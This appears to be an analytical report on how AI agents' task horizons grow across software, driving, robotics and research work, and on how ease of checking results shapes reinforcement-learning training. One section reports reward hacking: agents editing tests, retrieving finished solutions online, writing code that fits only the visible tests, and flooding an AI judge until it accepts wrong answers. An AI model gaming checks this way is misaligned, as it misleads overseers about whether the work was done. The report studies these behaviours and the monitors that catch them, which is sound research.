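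Later data therefore neither overturn nor confirm the slow growth in the 2025 comparison. At Tesla's earlier rate, the horizon should have roughly doubled between early 2025 and May 2026, but the tracker's figure rose 20-fold and fell back within that period, so it can't show a change that small. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of self-driving, has said that driving without supervision requires as many miles per critical intervention as people drive between collisions. Going from 489 miles to Tesla's figure of 660,000 takes 10.4 doublings, which is about 12 years at 14 months per doubling and three and a half years at 4 months. Because the growth rate is so uncertain, driving is a weak test of whether ease of checking explains growth.

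### Robots

Robotics researchers usually measure task length in steps instead of human time. *Robotic Manipulation via Imitation Learning* (2025) describes a common measure from the CALVIN benchmark, the average number of instructions in a chain that a robot completes in order before its first error. Most recorded tasks are also very short. *WorldOracle* (2026) found that robot recordings in DROID, a large public dataset, had a median length of 14.8 seconds and that 85% lasted 30 seconds or less.

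The constant-failure model fits well when task length is measured in steps. *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026) tested a system on 20 simulated household tasks, five times each, and it failed 53 of the 100 attempts. Manipulation errors such as dropping or misplacing an object caused 47 of the failures, and poor planning caused only one. The model that carried out single steps succeeded 80% of the time, so if steps failed independently, a task of *n* steps would succeed with probability 0.8ⁿ. The success rate would be 41% for four steps and 3.5% for fifteen, and the 50% horizon would be about three steps. As expected, success was lower on tasks of 5 to 15 steps than on tasks of 2 to 4. With steps of about 15 seconds, the horizon would be under a minute, but this is a rough guess because robot recordings don't show how long a person would take by hand.

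Length is often a poor guide to difficulty for robots. In the real-robot tests of *Foresight* (2026), one control model succeeded on 8% of attempts at a precise task with toy bricks and 50% of attempts at arranging objects, although every attempt had the same number of steps. *Action Windows Are Inherently Temporal* (2026) tests tasks that are hard because they are short. In one, the robot has about a quarter of a second to catch a falling ruler. Human operators scored 85.4% across the benchmark at full speed and 67.2% on tasks that begin suddenly, while automated methods struggled to complete any tasks. A longer time limit makes such tasks easier, whereas task horizons are based on the assumption that longer tasks are harder.

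The nearest thing to a growth series covers only July to October 2026. In *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics*, Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026) had nine general-purpose language models control a pair of real robot arms. The models saw camera images and chose where to move each gripper, with a limit of 40 actions. There were six tasks, such as stacking bowls and capping a pen, with 20 attempts per task and partial credit for completed steps.

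The best average score doubled every 53.9 days, with a 95% interval of 36 to 60 days. The score measures progress on fixed tasks and can't exceed 100%, so this isn't a doubling time for a task horizon. The best models already scored 45 to 48%, so the trend would reach 100% in about two months. GPT-6 Astra graded the videos of every attempt, including its own.

All the newer models recognised that the bowls were too wide to grip except by the rim, but a gripper holding a thin rim gave almost the same reading as an empty one. The stronger models checked their grip by trying to lift the bowl, and stacked the bowls in at least 70% of attempts. The weaker ones wasted actions gripping bowls they already held, and succeeded in at most 25%. Most of the stronger models' failures followed an error they couldn't undo, such as knocking an object off the table or squeezing a pen lid so that it shot out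 of reach.

Leet and colleagues believe that a larger action limit would almost certainly raise completion rates, because most models were still making progress when they ran out of actions. *MotorMind* (2026) tested a different system in simulation and found that longer time limits did not raise its success rate above the 66.7% it reached with 300 seconds. The rate was the same with 450 seconds, 50% with 900 seconds and 60% with an hour. Extra time can help only if the robot's mistakes are reversible. In a separate experiment that Leet and colleagues describe, Astra succeeded at least 80% of the time in seven of eight versions of tasks on a real robot arm, such as folding a towel, but needed tens of minutes and tens of dollars for each.

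## How checkable results become training signals

After a failed coding run, a script restores the saved files, the agent starts again, and a test suite checks the result within seconds or minutes. But when a robot knocks a bowl off a table, somebody has to pick it up before the next attempt. Such differences underlie a popular explanation for why agents improve faster in some domains than in others: developers can train models most easily on work they can check automatically.

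### What makes a result easy to check

In 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei pointed out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that many tasks take much longer to do than to check. A Sudoku puzzle takes a while to solve, but a finished grid is easy to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. Other tasks take far longer to check than to do. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it improves people's health would take years.

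People can make checking easier by doing some of the work in advance. Once someone has written an answer key for a mathematics contest or a good set of tests for a program, each further check takes almost no effort. Kim separates these two cases in *Rethinking Verifiability*. An agent that has a program's tests can keep running them on its own work after training, but an agent trained on contest problems has no answer key when it faces a new one.

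Wei's "verifier's law" is the claim that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He lists five properties that make a task verifiable: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the verdict closely tracks the solution's quality, and the check can rank solutions from better to worse. Most benchmarks lack the last property because they only mark answers right or wrong, but averaging those marks over many examples gives a graded score. Wei reasons that neural networks learn through many small updates, so fast and accurate checks allow more updates with more information in each. He thinks this is why AI has progressed faster in the digital world than in the physical one.

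Andrej Karpathy, a former head of AI at Tesla, made a similar claim in a post that the blogger Simon Willison (2025) quotes. He called verifiability "the new most predictive feature to look at" and described it as the extent to which an AI can practise something. Practice requires an environment that can be reset, allows many attempts and scores each one automatically. O'Reilly's *Software 2.0 Means Verifiable AI* quotes him as saying that verifiability drives the "jagged" frontier, the uneven pattern of what language models can and can't do. Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* gives the example of models that excel at code and mathematics but give silly advice about whether to walk 50 metres to a car wash.

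The evidence for the law is weaker than its name suggests. Wei notes that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks and that nearly all of them are easy to check. But he also says that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. If researchers rarely build tests of work that is hard to check, solved benchmarks are weak evidence of how fast AI improves at that work. In a comparison that Willison also quotes, Karpathy later contrasted OpenAI's coding agent, which can restructure a whole code base in an hour, with ChatGPT's voice mode, which fumbles simple questions. He gave verifiable rewards as one of two reasons for the gap, but voice mode also ran on a much older model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of checking.

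Wei's list also leaves out resistance to gaming, or how well a check holds up when an agent looks for ways to pass it without doing the work. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team treats this as a separate requirement and argues that each common kind of verifier has a weakness. Tests are cheap to run and fairly robust but cover only a small part of what the user wanted. AI judges are also cheap to run and consider more of the user's intent, but agents learn to exploit them. Experts avoid both problems but can't check enough work.

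Even expert judgment is a noisy standard. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals compared pieces of work from their own occupations without knowing who or what had produced them. Each comparison took over an hour, and the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. An AI grader agreed with them 66% of the time.

| Part of verifiability | Tests or an answer key | AI model as judge | Expert |
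|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed right answer | Clear, but may miss part of what the user wanted | Depends on the judge's training and instructions | Often disputed |
| Speed | Seconds to minutes | Seconds to minutes | An hour or more for long work |
| Cost of each check | Close to zero | Low | High |
| Low noise | Good for whatever the tests cover | Moderate | Moderate |
| Partial credit | Only if the tests score parts separately | Easy | Easy |
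| Resistance to gaming | Fairly good | Poor | Good |

### The training loop

In a December 2025 review that Willison quotes, Karpathy described reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as that year's major new stage in training language models. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward*, ran a small version of it on competition mathematics, with Qwen3-4B-Base as the model. The loop works as follows:

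1. The model attempts a batch of problems. In each round of this experiment it wrote one answer to each of 1,024 problems.
2. A verifier checks the results. Here a program compared the final answer with the answer key.
3. The verdict becomes a reward, which was 1 for a match and 0 for anything else.
4. An update adjusts the model so that the steps in better-than-expected answers become more likely and the steps in worse ones less likely. A limit on each update stops the model from changing too much at once.
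5. The loop repeats, 60 times in this case. As success rates rise, developers can add longer tasks that the model would previously have failed almost every time.

The update depends on how an attempt compares with what was expected of the model. In the variant that Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, use, the model tries each problem several times and the expectation is simply the average reward:

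$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} R_j$$

Here *R*ᵢ is the reward for attempt *i*, *G* is the number of attempts, and *A*ᵢ sets the direction and size of the update. If one of eight attempts succeeds, the average reward is 0.125, so *A*ᵢ is +0.875 for the success and −0.125 for each failure. If all eight fail, every *A*ᵢ is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

All eight attempts fail more often on longer tasks. With a slope of 0.6 and independent attempts, all eight would fail 29% of the time on a task eight times as long as the 50% horizon, and 68% of the time on a task 32 times as long. Partial credit helps because it separates a near miss from a hopeless attempt. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) recommends it when the reward stays at zero. The paper also warns that models learn to exploit a reward with several components,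 and recommends making the extra credit depend on a correct final answer.

Some tasks are easy to check but still too hard for a model to learn. Verma trained a 14-billion-parameter model on real software bugs, and it still didn't learn after he fixed the instability in his training runs, so he switched to having it learn from a stronger model. Wei's law is consistent with this because it applies only to tasks that are "possible to solve", but that condition also makes the law hard to disprove.

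### What checking costs beyond the horizon

Models learn most from tasks that they sometimes fail, so developers want to train on tasks longer than the current horizon, where successes are rare. A task eight times as long as the 50% horizon is three doublings beyond it. At a slope of 0.6 the log-odds of success are −1.8, which is a success rate of 14%, or about one success in seven attempts. The average number of attempts per success follows from the logistic curve:

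$$N = 1 + \left(\frac{t}{h}\right)^{b/\ln 2}$$

When *b* is 0.6, the exponent is 0.87, so the number of attempts grows almost in proportion to task length. Somebody or something has to check every attempt, including the failures.

Seven program checks take a few minutes at most and cost almost nothing, while seven hour-long expert reviews take a full working day. Patwardhan and colleagues valued their tasks at each occupation's median wage, which works out to about $42 an hour. At that rate, the reviews would cost about $300 per success.

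The table extends the example to other task lengths. The last column assumes that the verifier accepts every correct result and 5% of the wrong ones.

| Task length relative to 50% horizon | Success rate | Attempts per success | Expert review per success | Accepted results that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 2 | $84 | 5% |
| 2 times | 35% | 2.8 | $119 | 8% |
| 4 times | 23% | 4.3 | $181 | 14% |
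| 8 times | 14% | 7 | $296 | 23% |
| 16 times | 8% | 12 | $505 | 36% |
| 32 times | 5% | 21 | $886 | 50% |

Verifier noise therefore does more damage on long tasks. A verifier that is quite reliable on tasks at the agent's horizon would reward as many wrong results as right ones on tasks 32 times as long, even with the same error rate.

Training also needs far more than one success. Yin and colleagues' model wrote about 61,000 answers, and the whole run, including checking, took 2.6 hours on eight graphics processors. A person spending one minute on each answer would need over 1,000 hours to check them all. At an hour per answer, which is closer to what long professional work requires, checking would take about 30 working years and cost about $2.6 million.

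In practice, the comparison is less extreme for two reasons. First, the attempts themselves cost money. If each attempt at a long task used $200 of computing, seven attempts would cost $1,400, and expert review would add only about a fifth to that. Second, attempts at the same task aren't independent. Agents fail some tasks every time, as GPT-5 did on METR's suite, and on those tasks cheap checks would only confirm repeated failure.

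### Replacing the verifier with a learned judge

Yin and colleagues tested whether the verifier itself matters by training the same model twice on the same 5,000 mathematics problems in the same order. The reward came from a program with the answer key in one run and from a reward model in the other. The reward model was a separate AI model that had learned from people's preferences between answers and never saw the key. The two runs took similar amounts of time, 2.6 hours with the program and 3.0 hours with the reward model.

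| Test | Before training | With the verifier | With the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (competition problems) | 71.6% | 79.8% (+8.2) | 78.8% (+7.2) |
| AIME (harder contest) | 7.7% | 14.3% (+6.6) | 12.5% (+4.8) |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad problems) | 38.7% | 41.3% (+2.6) | 38.8% (+0.1) |
| Minerva (mathematics and science) | 35.7% | 47.8% (+12.1) | 47.8% (+12.1) |
| MBPP (short programs) | 44.1% | 61.1% (+17.0) | 57.6% (+13.5) |

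The reward model achieved most of the gain without checking whether any answer was right. On MATH500 the two runs differed by five problems out of 500. The verifier had a clearer advantage on harder problems, but that didn't fully hold when Yin and colleagues repeated the experiment with a model twice the size. With the larger model, the verifier added 14.0 points on MATH500 and the reward model 11.4, while on AIME the reward model added more (6.4 points against 5.0).

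Training with the reward model on ordinary chat requests, with no mathematics problems, raised the MATH500 score to 79.2%. Training on mathematics with a verifier transferred less well to open-ended answers. On AlpacaEval, which tests such answers, the model trained on mathematics scored 29.9% and the one trained on chat scored 61.2%.

So a small model giving short answers can get most of the improvement without a verifier. This counts against the strict form of Wei's law, in which ease of training is proportional to verifiability. The training still relied on checking, though, because the reward model learned from a large collection of human judgements made in advance.

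The result may not extend to the long tasks that set agents' horizons. Yin and colleagues tested only single answers of limited length and left long agentic tasks for future work. Their gains also came quickly, with 1,000 chat requests raising MATH500 to 76.4%, so training may mostly have drawn out abilities the model already had. Sixty rounds is also a short time to learn a judge's weaknesses. According to *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, training against a weak verifier produces gains that an independent panel doesn't confirm, and the gap widens as training continues.

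### How agents game a checkable reward

A verifier checks a proxy for what the developer wants, such as whether a set of tests passes. An agent can sometimes satisfy the tests without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Training makes this worse because any trick that earns a reward becomes more likely on later attempts.

The Qwen Team gave agents coding tasks from real software projects and rewarded them for passing the projects' tests. Some agents looked up the original fix online, while others edited the tests or wrote code that fitted only the tests they could see. The team had already removed later changes from the project histories and cut off network access where a task didn't need it, but agents still retrieved the finished solution in 4% of runs. Those runs passed 72% of the time, compared with 60% overall.

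The team then added a monitor that read each run's full record of commands and reduced the reward for suspicious ones. Averaged over three benchmarks, the results were:

| | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without a shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed with a shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| All passes | 68.8% | 61.1% |

Anyone who counted only passes would have concluded that the monitor made the model worse, and the error would carry over to estimates of its task horizon. At a slope of 0.6, the difference between 40.2% and 68.8% is about two doublings, so the measured horizon of the model without the monitor could be nearly four times too long. This is an upper estimate because the agents might have solved some of those tasks honestly, but the 60.5% may also include shortcuts that the monitor didn't recognise.

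Long tasks give agents more time to find shortcuts and a stronger incentive to take them. In *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long programming tasks, attempted exploits used between 5% and 45% as many tokens as honest work on the same task. Agents tried to cheat on 15 of the 20 audited tasks, although none earned a reward by cheating. The paper also cites a finding that agents could game the verifiers of over 15% of tasks across five other benchmarks.

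Developers can make verifiers harder to fool, but they have to do it task by task. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) tested its verifiers during development by attacking them. Its grader rebuilds the program from source and runs the agent's code under an account that can't read the expected outputs or write the reward. In a web page layout task, a program that always gave the most common value for one property would have been right about that property for most elements, so the grader credits an element only if all its values are correct.

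AI judges are easier to fool than programs. During training experiments for *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI assistants, an agent learned to fill its messages with increasingly complicated code, which overwhelmed the AI judge until it accepted wrong results. An extra check on style stopped this. Because nothing guarantees that learned verifiers are sound, *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) ranks them below programs and physical experiments. Programs can be fooled too, and Verma reports a run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

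### Rubrics for work without a verifier

There may be no answer key for an essay or a piece of medical advice, but an expert can still write a rubric, which is a checklist of what a good answer should contain. An AI judge applies the rubric to each attempt and the score becomes the reward, so the expert only does the work once. In a run like Yin and colleagues', where the model answered each problem about 12 times, an hour spent writing a rubric would replace about 12 hours of review. A rubric also gives partial credit to answers that meet only some of its criteria.

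Agents can game a fixed rubric too. When Motwani and colleagues trained a model to write short fiction against one, the reward rose steadily, but the stories stopped improving within a few hundred steps. They then had the judge, a frozen copy of the original model, compare pairs of stories instead of scoring each one. They also added a criterion to the rubric every 100 steps and always gave the newest one half the weight. With three criteria, the newest counts for a half and the other two for a quarter each. By the time the model has learned to exploit one criterion, a newer one carries half the weight.

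The model trained this way kept improving past 1,000 steps. Human readers preferred its stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time. The method also improved scores by 14.6% on HealthBench, a test of health conversations. These are gains over a small starting model, so they don't show that the stories are good by professional standards.

The Qwen Team used rubrics for web pages, which can pass every test and still look bad or respond wrongly to a click. Each task had about 26 criteria covering function, content, appearance and ease of use. A judge that saw only the code and screenshots rewarded longer code, so models learned to write more of it. A second judge, which clicked through each page in a browser and scored what happened, did not have this bias. When the team used this judge to pick the best of four attempts as training examples, the model's score from human evaluators rose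 from 78 to 84.

Users' replies can also serve as a training signal. One team collected conversations between its company's engineers and a coding assistant, and had a model label each reply as approval, rejection or neither. The model labeled 20% of the replies as rejections and only 3.5% as approvals, because people tend to move on to the next request when the work is right. Training on these labels raised the score on one private benchmark by 13.3 points.

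The rubric judge's inaccuracy on single pieces of work is a harder problem. The static judge ranked eight models much as people did (correlations of 0.81 to 0.91), but it agreed with people on only 34 to 41% of individual comparisons. Its errors largely cancel out over hundreds of tasks, so it is useful for ranking models, but in training each error rewards the wrong attempt.

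## Work that no program can check

METR's software horizons up to mid-2026 cover only work that a program can score. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's warning that automatic scoring tends to make tasks less open-ended and less dependent on value judgements. People have to judge the results of other work, so most of the evidence about it comes from small samples.

### Code that passes its tests

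In its *Research Update* (2025), METR scored one agent's code both with tests and by human review. It used 18 issues from two open-source projects, 15 from the JavaScript library stdlib and three from Hypothesis, a Python testing tool. The projects' maintainers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours to solve each issue, 1.3 hours on average, and had written tests for their solutions.

The agent was Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a simple scaffold. It never saw the maintainers' tests, and METR threw out runs in which it found the maintainers' solution online. Its code passed all the tests 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 points. Reviewers then took one run from each of 15 issues and judged whether the project could merge the code, or accept it, without substantial further work. None of the 15 was ready to merge, including the four that had passed every test. The reviewers looked for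 five kinds of fault:

| Fault | Runs that failed the tests | Runs that passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 11 of 11 | 1 of 4 |
| Too few tests of its own | 10 of 11 | 4 of 4 |
| Missing or incorrect documentation | 8 of 9 | 3 of 4 |
| Formatting or typing errors | 8 of 11 | 3 of 4 |
| Other problems, such as code that is hard to maintain | 7 of 11 | 2 of 4 |

One stdlib issue was a request for a function that cuts text without splitting an emoji. The agent's version passed all the tests and did the same job as the maintainer's. But it was longer than necessary and reimplemented something the library already had, and its own tests, documentation and formatting fell short. METR estimated that the fixes would take 15 minutes.

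METR estimated that runs that passed the tests needed an average of 26 minutes of repair, about a third of the time a maintainer took to do the whole issue. The average for all 15 runs was 42 minutes. An agent that leaves 42 minutes of work on a 78-minute issue saves at most 36 minutes, and a person has to spend some of those reading the agent's code. This may help explain why experienced developers worked more slowly with AI tools in METR's randomised trial, a result that had puzzled METR. METR calls the repair times very rough because its reviewers estimated them without consulting the maintainers.

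Some of the faults would be easy to check automatically. Standard tools find formatting errors and measure how much of a program its tests cover, so a developer could add both checks to the scoring program. But every run had at least three of the five faults, so even the runs that passed the tests would still have had a problem with documentation, code quality or a function that the tests missed.

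The review results also limit how long the agent's task horizon could be on this work. If 18% of its solutions were ready to merge, all 15 would fail review about 5% of the time, so a rate much above 18% is unlikely. If every issue is treated as 78 minutes long and the slope is 0.6, an 18% success rate gives a 50% horizon of about 14 minutes. Scoring by tests gives 44 minutes, or 24 if only the 15 reviewed runs are counted. Scoring by human review therefore shortens the estimated horizon by a factor of at least two to three, and possibly far more, because zero successes are compatible with any shorter horizon.

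The sample is small, especially for the runs that passed. If half of all passing solutions were ready to merge, there would still be a 6% chance of finding none in four. Both projects are also large and mature, with higher standards for documentation and testing than most software. METR thinks a better scaffold, or instructions written for each project, might have narrowed the gap.

Later data from ordinary projects look much better. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) found that projects merged 71% of 33,596 pull requests by coding agents (a pull request is a proposed change that a project's maintainers can accept or reject). But people choose which tasks to give an agent, reviewers may ask for corrections before they merge its work, and many projects have lower standards than stdlib, so the higher rate doesn't mean that agents had overcome the problems METR found. *Why Are Agentic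 Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) examined 9,799 pull requests that people had reviewed and concluded that merge rates alone don't reliably show what an agent can do. Projects usually merged code from OpenAI's Codex and from Cursor with little discussion, while code from Copilot and Devin more often went through several exchanges with a reviewer.

The merge rates don't follow ease of checking in any simple way either. Documentation had the highest rate of any kind of work, at 84%, although no program can judge whether an explanation is clear. GitHub's Copilot had its lowest rate, 27%, on changes meant to make programs faster, even though speed is easy to measure. Documentation changes may be merged more often because they are small and unlikely to break anything. Without data on how long each pull request would take a person, nobody can separate the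 effect of the kind of work from the effect of its length.

### Designing evaluations and judging arguments

For their November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues gave models judgement tasks related to AI research. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, which is METR's own line of work, and METR researchers rated the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

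Accounts of the first task seem to conflict. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also reports that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These statements conflict if the bar is usefulness, but both could be true if the bar is a lower standard or if "borderline" means that the raters couldn't decide. Either way, the best designs came close to being useful to METR without clearly succeeding.

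The philosophy result matters for training as well as measurement, because an AI judge that is worse than people at scoring arguments would give a poorer reward for writing them. The summary doesn't give the size of the gap, so it isn't clear how much poorer the reward would be.

METR can't easily turn ratings like these into a task horizon. With a slope of 0.6, doubling an agent's horizon raises its success rate from 50% to about 65% on tasks at the old horizon. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, METR would need about 170 rated results per model. At an hour per rating, one expert would need more than four weeks of full-time work per model. METR's ordinary software evaluation involves about 1,000 runs per model, and a program scores nearly all of them.

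Lee notes that people in real workplaces may also disagree on whether someone did a task well, and that this affects judgements of human workers too. Disagreement among raters adds noise, so a reliable comparison would need even more than 170 ratings. Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers behind the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

### Research tasks inside AI companies

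AI companies can observe far more real work than METR could pay people to rate. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defined as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The announcement is compatible with the 35% success rate OpenAI reported two months later for tasks of four to eight hours, because that rate covers tasks that agents finish on their own.

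*The Real World vs the Graphs*, by Naam, puts Google's 80% horizon at 9 minutes but gives no growth rate, because Google published data for only one period. OpenAI has published monthly success rates. Naam estimates its 80% horizon at 16 minutes and argues that it grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or the forecasting scenario AI 2027 would predict.

The 19-month doubling time calculated earlier from OpenAI's success rates seems to support him, but it depends on how many of the requests were possible in the first place. Suppose that a share *u* of requests at every length is too unclear or too flawed for any agent to complete. The observed success rate is then:

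$$p_{\text{observed}} = (1-u)\,p$$

Here *p* is the agent's success rate on the requests it could have completed. If *u* were 20%, a perfect agent would succeed only 80% of the time, and its measured 80% horizon would be almost useless as a measure of its ability. The table shows how correcting for different values of *u* changes the horizons.

| Impossible requests | 80% horizon, March | 80% horizon, October | Doubling time at 80% | Doubling time at 50% |
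|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 min | 16 min | 19 months | 5.0 months |
| 10% | 15 min | 26 min | 9 months | 4.4 months |
| 20% | 19 min | 44 min | 6 months | 3.9 months |

If one request in five was impossible, the 80% horizon grew about three times as fast as in the raw figures. The 50% horizon is much less sensitive to impossible requests, and its doubling time is between 4 and 5 months in every row. The calculation assumes that *u* was the same in March and October and didn't depend on task length.

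Naam's adjustment for such requests also covers errors in the agents' tools, and he says the uncertainty barely affects his conclusions. His adjusted figure is 16 minutes, the same as the unadjusted one in the table, so his starting figure must be lower. The difference between the two calculations is another sign that the 80% horizon is uncertain. Four months is also a short period for judging growth, since a horizon that doubles every four months would double only once between June and October.

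According to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI warns that its staff may also have changed which tasks they give to agents as the models improved. So although the raw data show slow growth at 80%, this is weak evidence that agents are improving slowly.

### What could explain a 33-fold gap

Naam compares the company figures with projections based on METR's data. The projections use a rule of thumb that a gain of five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, doubles the 80% horizon. He finds that the projected horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's, which works out to about nine hours and six hours.

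The gap doesn't depend on those extrapolated hours. Naam gives METR's 80% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview as four hours, which is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. OpenAI's researchers were using newer models by October, so a comparison of models of the same age would probably show a larger gap.

**Human timings.** Naam puts the difference between newcomers' and experts' times at up to 10-fold and argues that it can't account for the whole gap. Dividing the gaps by that factor, and by the 5 and 18 at the ends of METR's range for contractors and maintainers, shows how much would be left:

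| Contractors' time relative to experts' | Gap left at OpenAI | Gap left at Google |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 6.6-fold | 8.2-fold |
| 10 times | 3.3-fold | 4.1-fold |
| 18 times | 1.8-fold | 2.3-fold |

**Unclear or impossible requests.** Naam's figure for OpenAI already includes an adjustment for such requests, so they should explain little of the remaining gap there. He doesn't describe the Google figure as adjusted, which may be one reason it is lower. If 10% of requests at Google were impossible, correcting for them could lengthen its 80% horizon considerably, as it does for OpenAI in the earlier table.

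**Difficulty of checking.** METR's review study is the best evidence on this part of the gap because it used the same code, issues and maintainers' times under both scoring methods. It found a factor of at least two to three, which is about the size of the gap left at OpenAI after a 10-fold correction for timings. Multiplying that factor by METR's range for timings gives a total of 10- to 54-fold, which includes both of Naam's figures. The two effects could therefore explain the gap, so Naam's comparison isn't evidence of some further large weakness in the agents. This isn't proof that they do explain it, since the study tested a 2025 model at a 50% success rate and the timings come from a handful of issues.

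Real work also differs from METR's tasks in ways unrelated to checking. Witkin quotes METR's list of these differences, which includes coordinating with others, working with limited resources and facing serious consequences for mistakes. Any of these could lower agents' success rates even if a program could check every result perfectly. The gap that remains after correcting for timings is therefore the most that difficulty of checking could explain at these companies.

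OpenAI's success rates for different kinds of work don't isolate that effect either. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure between August and October. If ease of checking were the main influence, infrastructure should have done better than communication, because a program can test software much more easily than it can judge writing. The more detailed rates don't fit neatly either:

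| Kind of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for running models efficiently | 25% |

Differences in task length could explain this whole pattern. On the October curve, an agent would succeed 79% of the time on tasks of about 18 minutes and 25% of the time on tasks of about 12 hours. Those are plausible lengths for checking on a training run and for rewriting part of a system that serves models, respectively. But OpenAI published its success rates for kinds of work without task lengths, so the rates show which work agents handle well today but not why.

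Researchers' opinions suggest more clearly that AI is weak at judgement. According to the Russian report, some OpenAI staff still think they are better than AI at choosing promising research directions and at assessing the quality of code, data and scientific writing, though one doubted that this advantage would last long. TechRadar adds that assignments that look finished can contain mistakes that take people substantial work to fix. Such mistakes matter more where no program can catch them, because a person has to notice them first.

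### Levels without a growth rate

METR's review study tested one model at one time, so it doesn't measure growth. The agent made partial progress on documentation, testing and code quality, and METR suggested that such skills might be improving about as fast as the ability to write working code, while lagging behind it. If task horizons double every four months, a two- to threefold gap is a lag of about four to six months. The true lag could be much longer, since METR's results set only a minimum for the gap.

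This suggestion can be tested. METR's 50% horizon for software grew about 12-fold between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6, released a year later. If the horizon under human review started at 14 minutes and grew as fast, it would have reached about 2.7 hours, and reviewers should find roughly 65% of Opus 4.6's solutions to the same issues ready to merge. A result near 65% would be strong evidence that the two kinds of skill improve together. A low result would be harder to interpret, because the 2025 horizon under review may have been much shorter than 14 minutes.

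METR's ratings of evaluation designs rose from "clearly below" to "borderline above" a bar, but that change can't be converted into a doubling time. Nobody knows how many doublings separate the two ratings, or whether the next step would be as large. On OpenAI's internal tasks, the 50% horizon doubles in about 4 to 5 months, but those tasks range from monitoring training runs to writing complex code. The combined figure could look the same even if agents improved quickly on the parts that a program can check and slowly on the rest.

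METR's review of Anthropic's internal data has a similar limitation. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR cautioned that the company's index measures easily verified tasks and may exaggerate real improvement. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't check whether work that is harder to verify sped up as much.

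The missing growth rate matters more than the level, as Naam's 33-fold gap shows. That gap is about five doublings, which would take 20 months at 4 months per doubling and about eight years at the 19 months per doubling implied by OpenAI's unadjusted 80% figures.

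## Do doubling times follow ease of checking?

Arguments about verifiability often combine two claims. The level claim is that agents have longer horizons in domains where results are easy to check, and the growth claim is that horizons in those domains double faster. Unequal growth eventually produces unequal levels. For example, if two domains start with equal horizons and one doubles every three months while the other doubles every six, the first horizon will be 16 times as long after two years. But a gap in level can also persist while both domains grow at the same rate, if agents started out worse at one kind of work.

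The measured domains don't fit either claim neatly. In 2026, the computer-use horizon was about 40 times shorter than the software horizon but was growing about as fast. In Kwa's 2025 comparison, Tesla's driving horizon was close to the software horizon but had grown far more slowly. Wei's law is about how easily developers can train a model, so it applies more directly to how fast horizons grow than to how long they are.

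### Rating the domains

The table rates eight kinds of work on the parts of verifiability, using rough judgements about how evaluators checked the results in each series. The first six rows have a growth figure and run roughly from easiest to hardest to check. An asterisk marks weak data. The horizons date from 2026, except those for driving and reviewed code, which date from 2025.

| Domain | Agreed answer | Speed and cost | Low noise | Partial credit | Hard to game | 50% horizon | Doubling time |
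|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle mathematics | Good | Good | Good | Poor | Good | 4.3 hours* | 2.5 months* |
| Cyber security | Good | Good | Good | Fair | Fair | Too long for AISI's tasks | 4.7 months |
| Software scored by tests | Good | Good | Fair | Fair | Fair | 12 hours* | 3.6 months |
| Computer use | Fair | Good | Fair | Fair | Fair | 18 minutes* | 4 months* |
| Text tasks from ordinary jobs | Poor | Fair | Fair | Good | Good | Not meaningful* | 2.7 months* |
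| Driving (Tesla) | Fair | Poor | Poor | Poor | Fair | 11 hours* | 14 months* |
| Robots handling objects | Good | Poor | Fair | Good | Fair | Under a minute* | No series |
| Code reviewed by maintainers | Fair | Poor | Fair | Good | Good | At most 14 minutes* | No series |

The broad division between domains that are easy to check and those that are hard to check is uncontroversial. *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (2026) classes mathematics, software and formal reasoning as easy to check because they have definitive reference solutions, and healthcare and business applications as hard to check because they need experts or AI judges.

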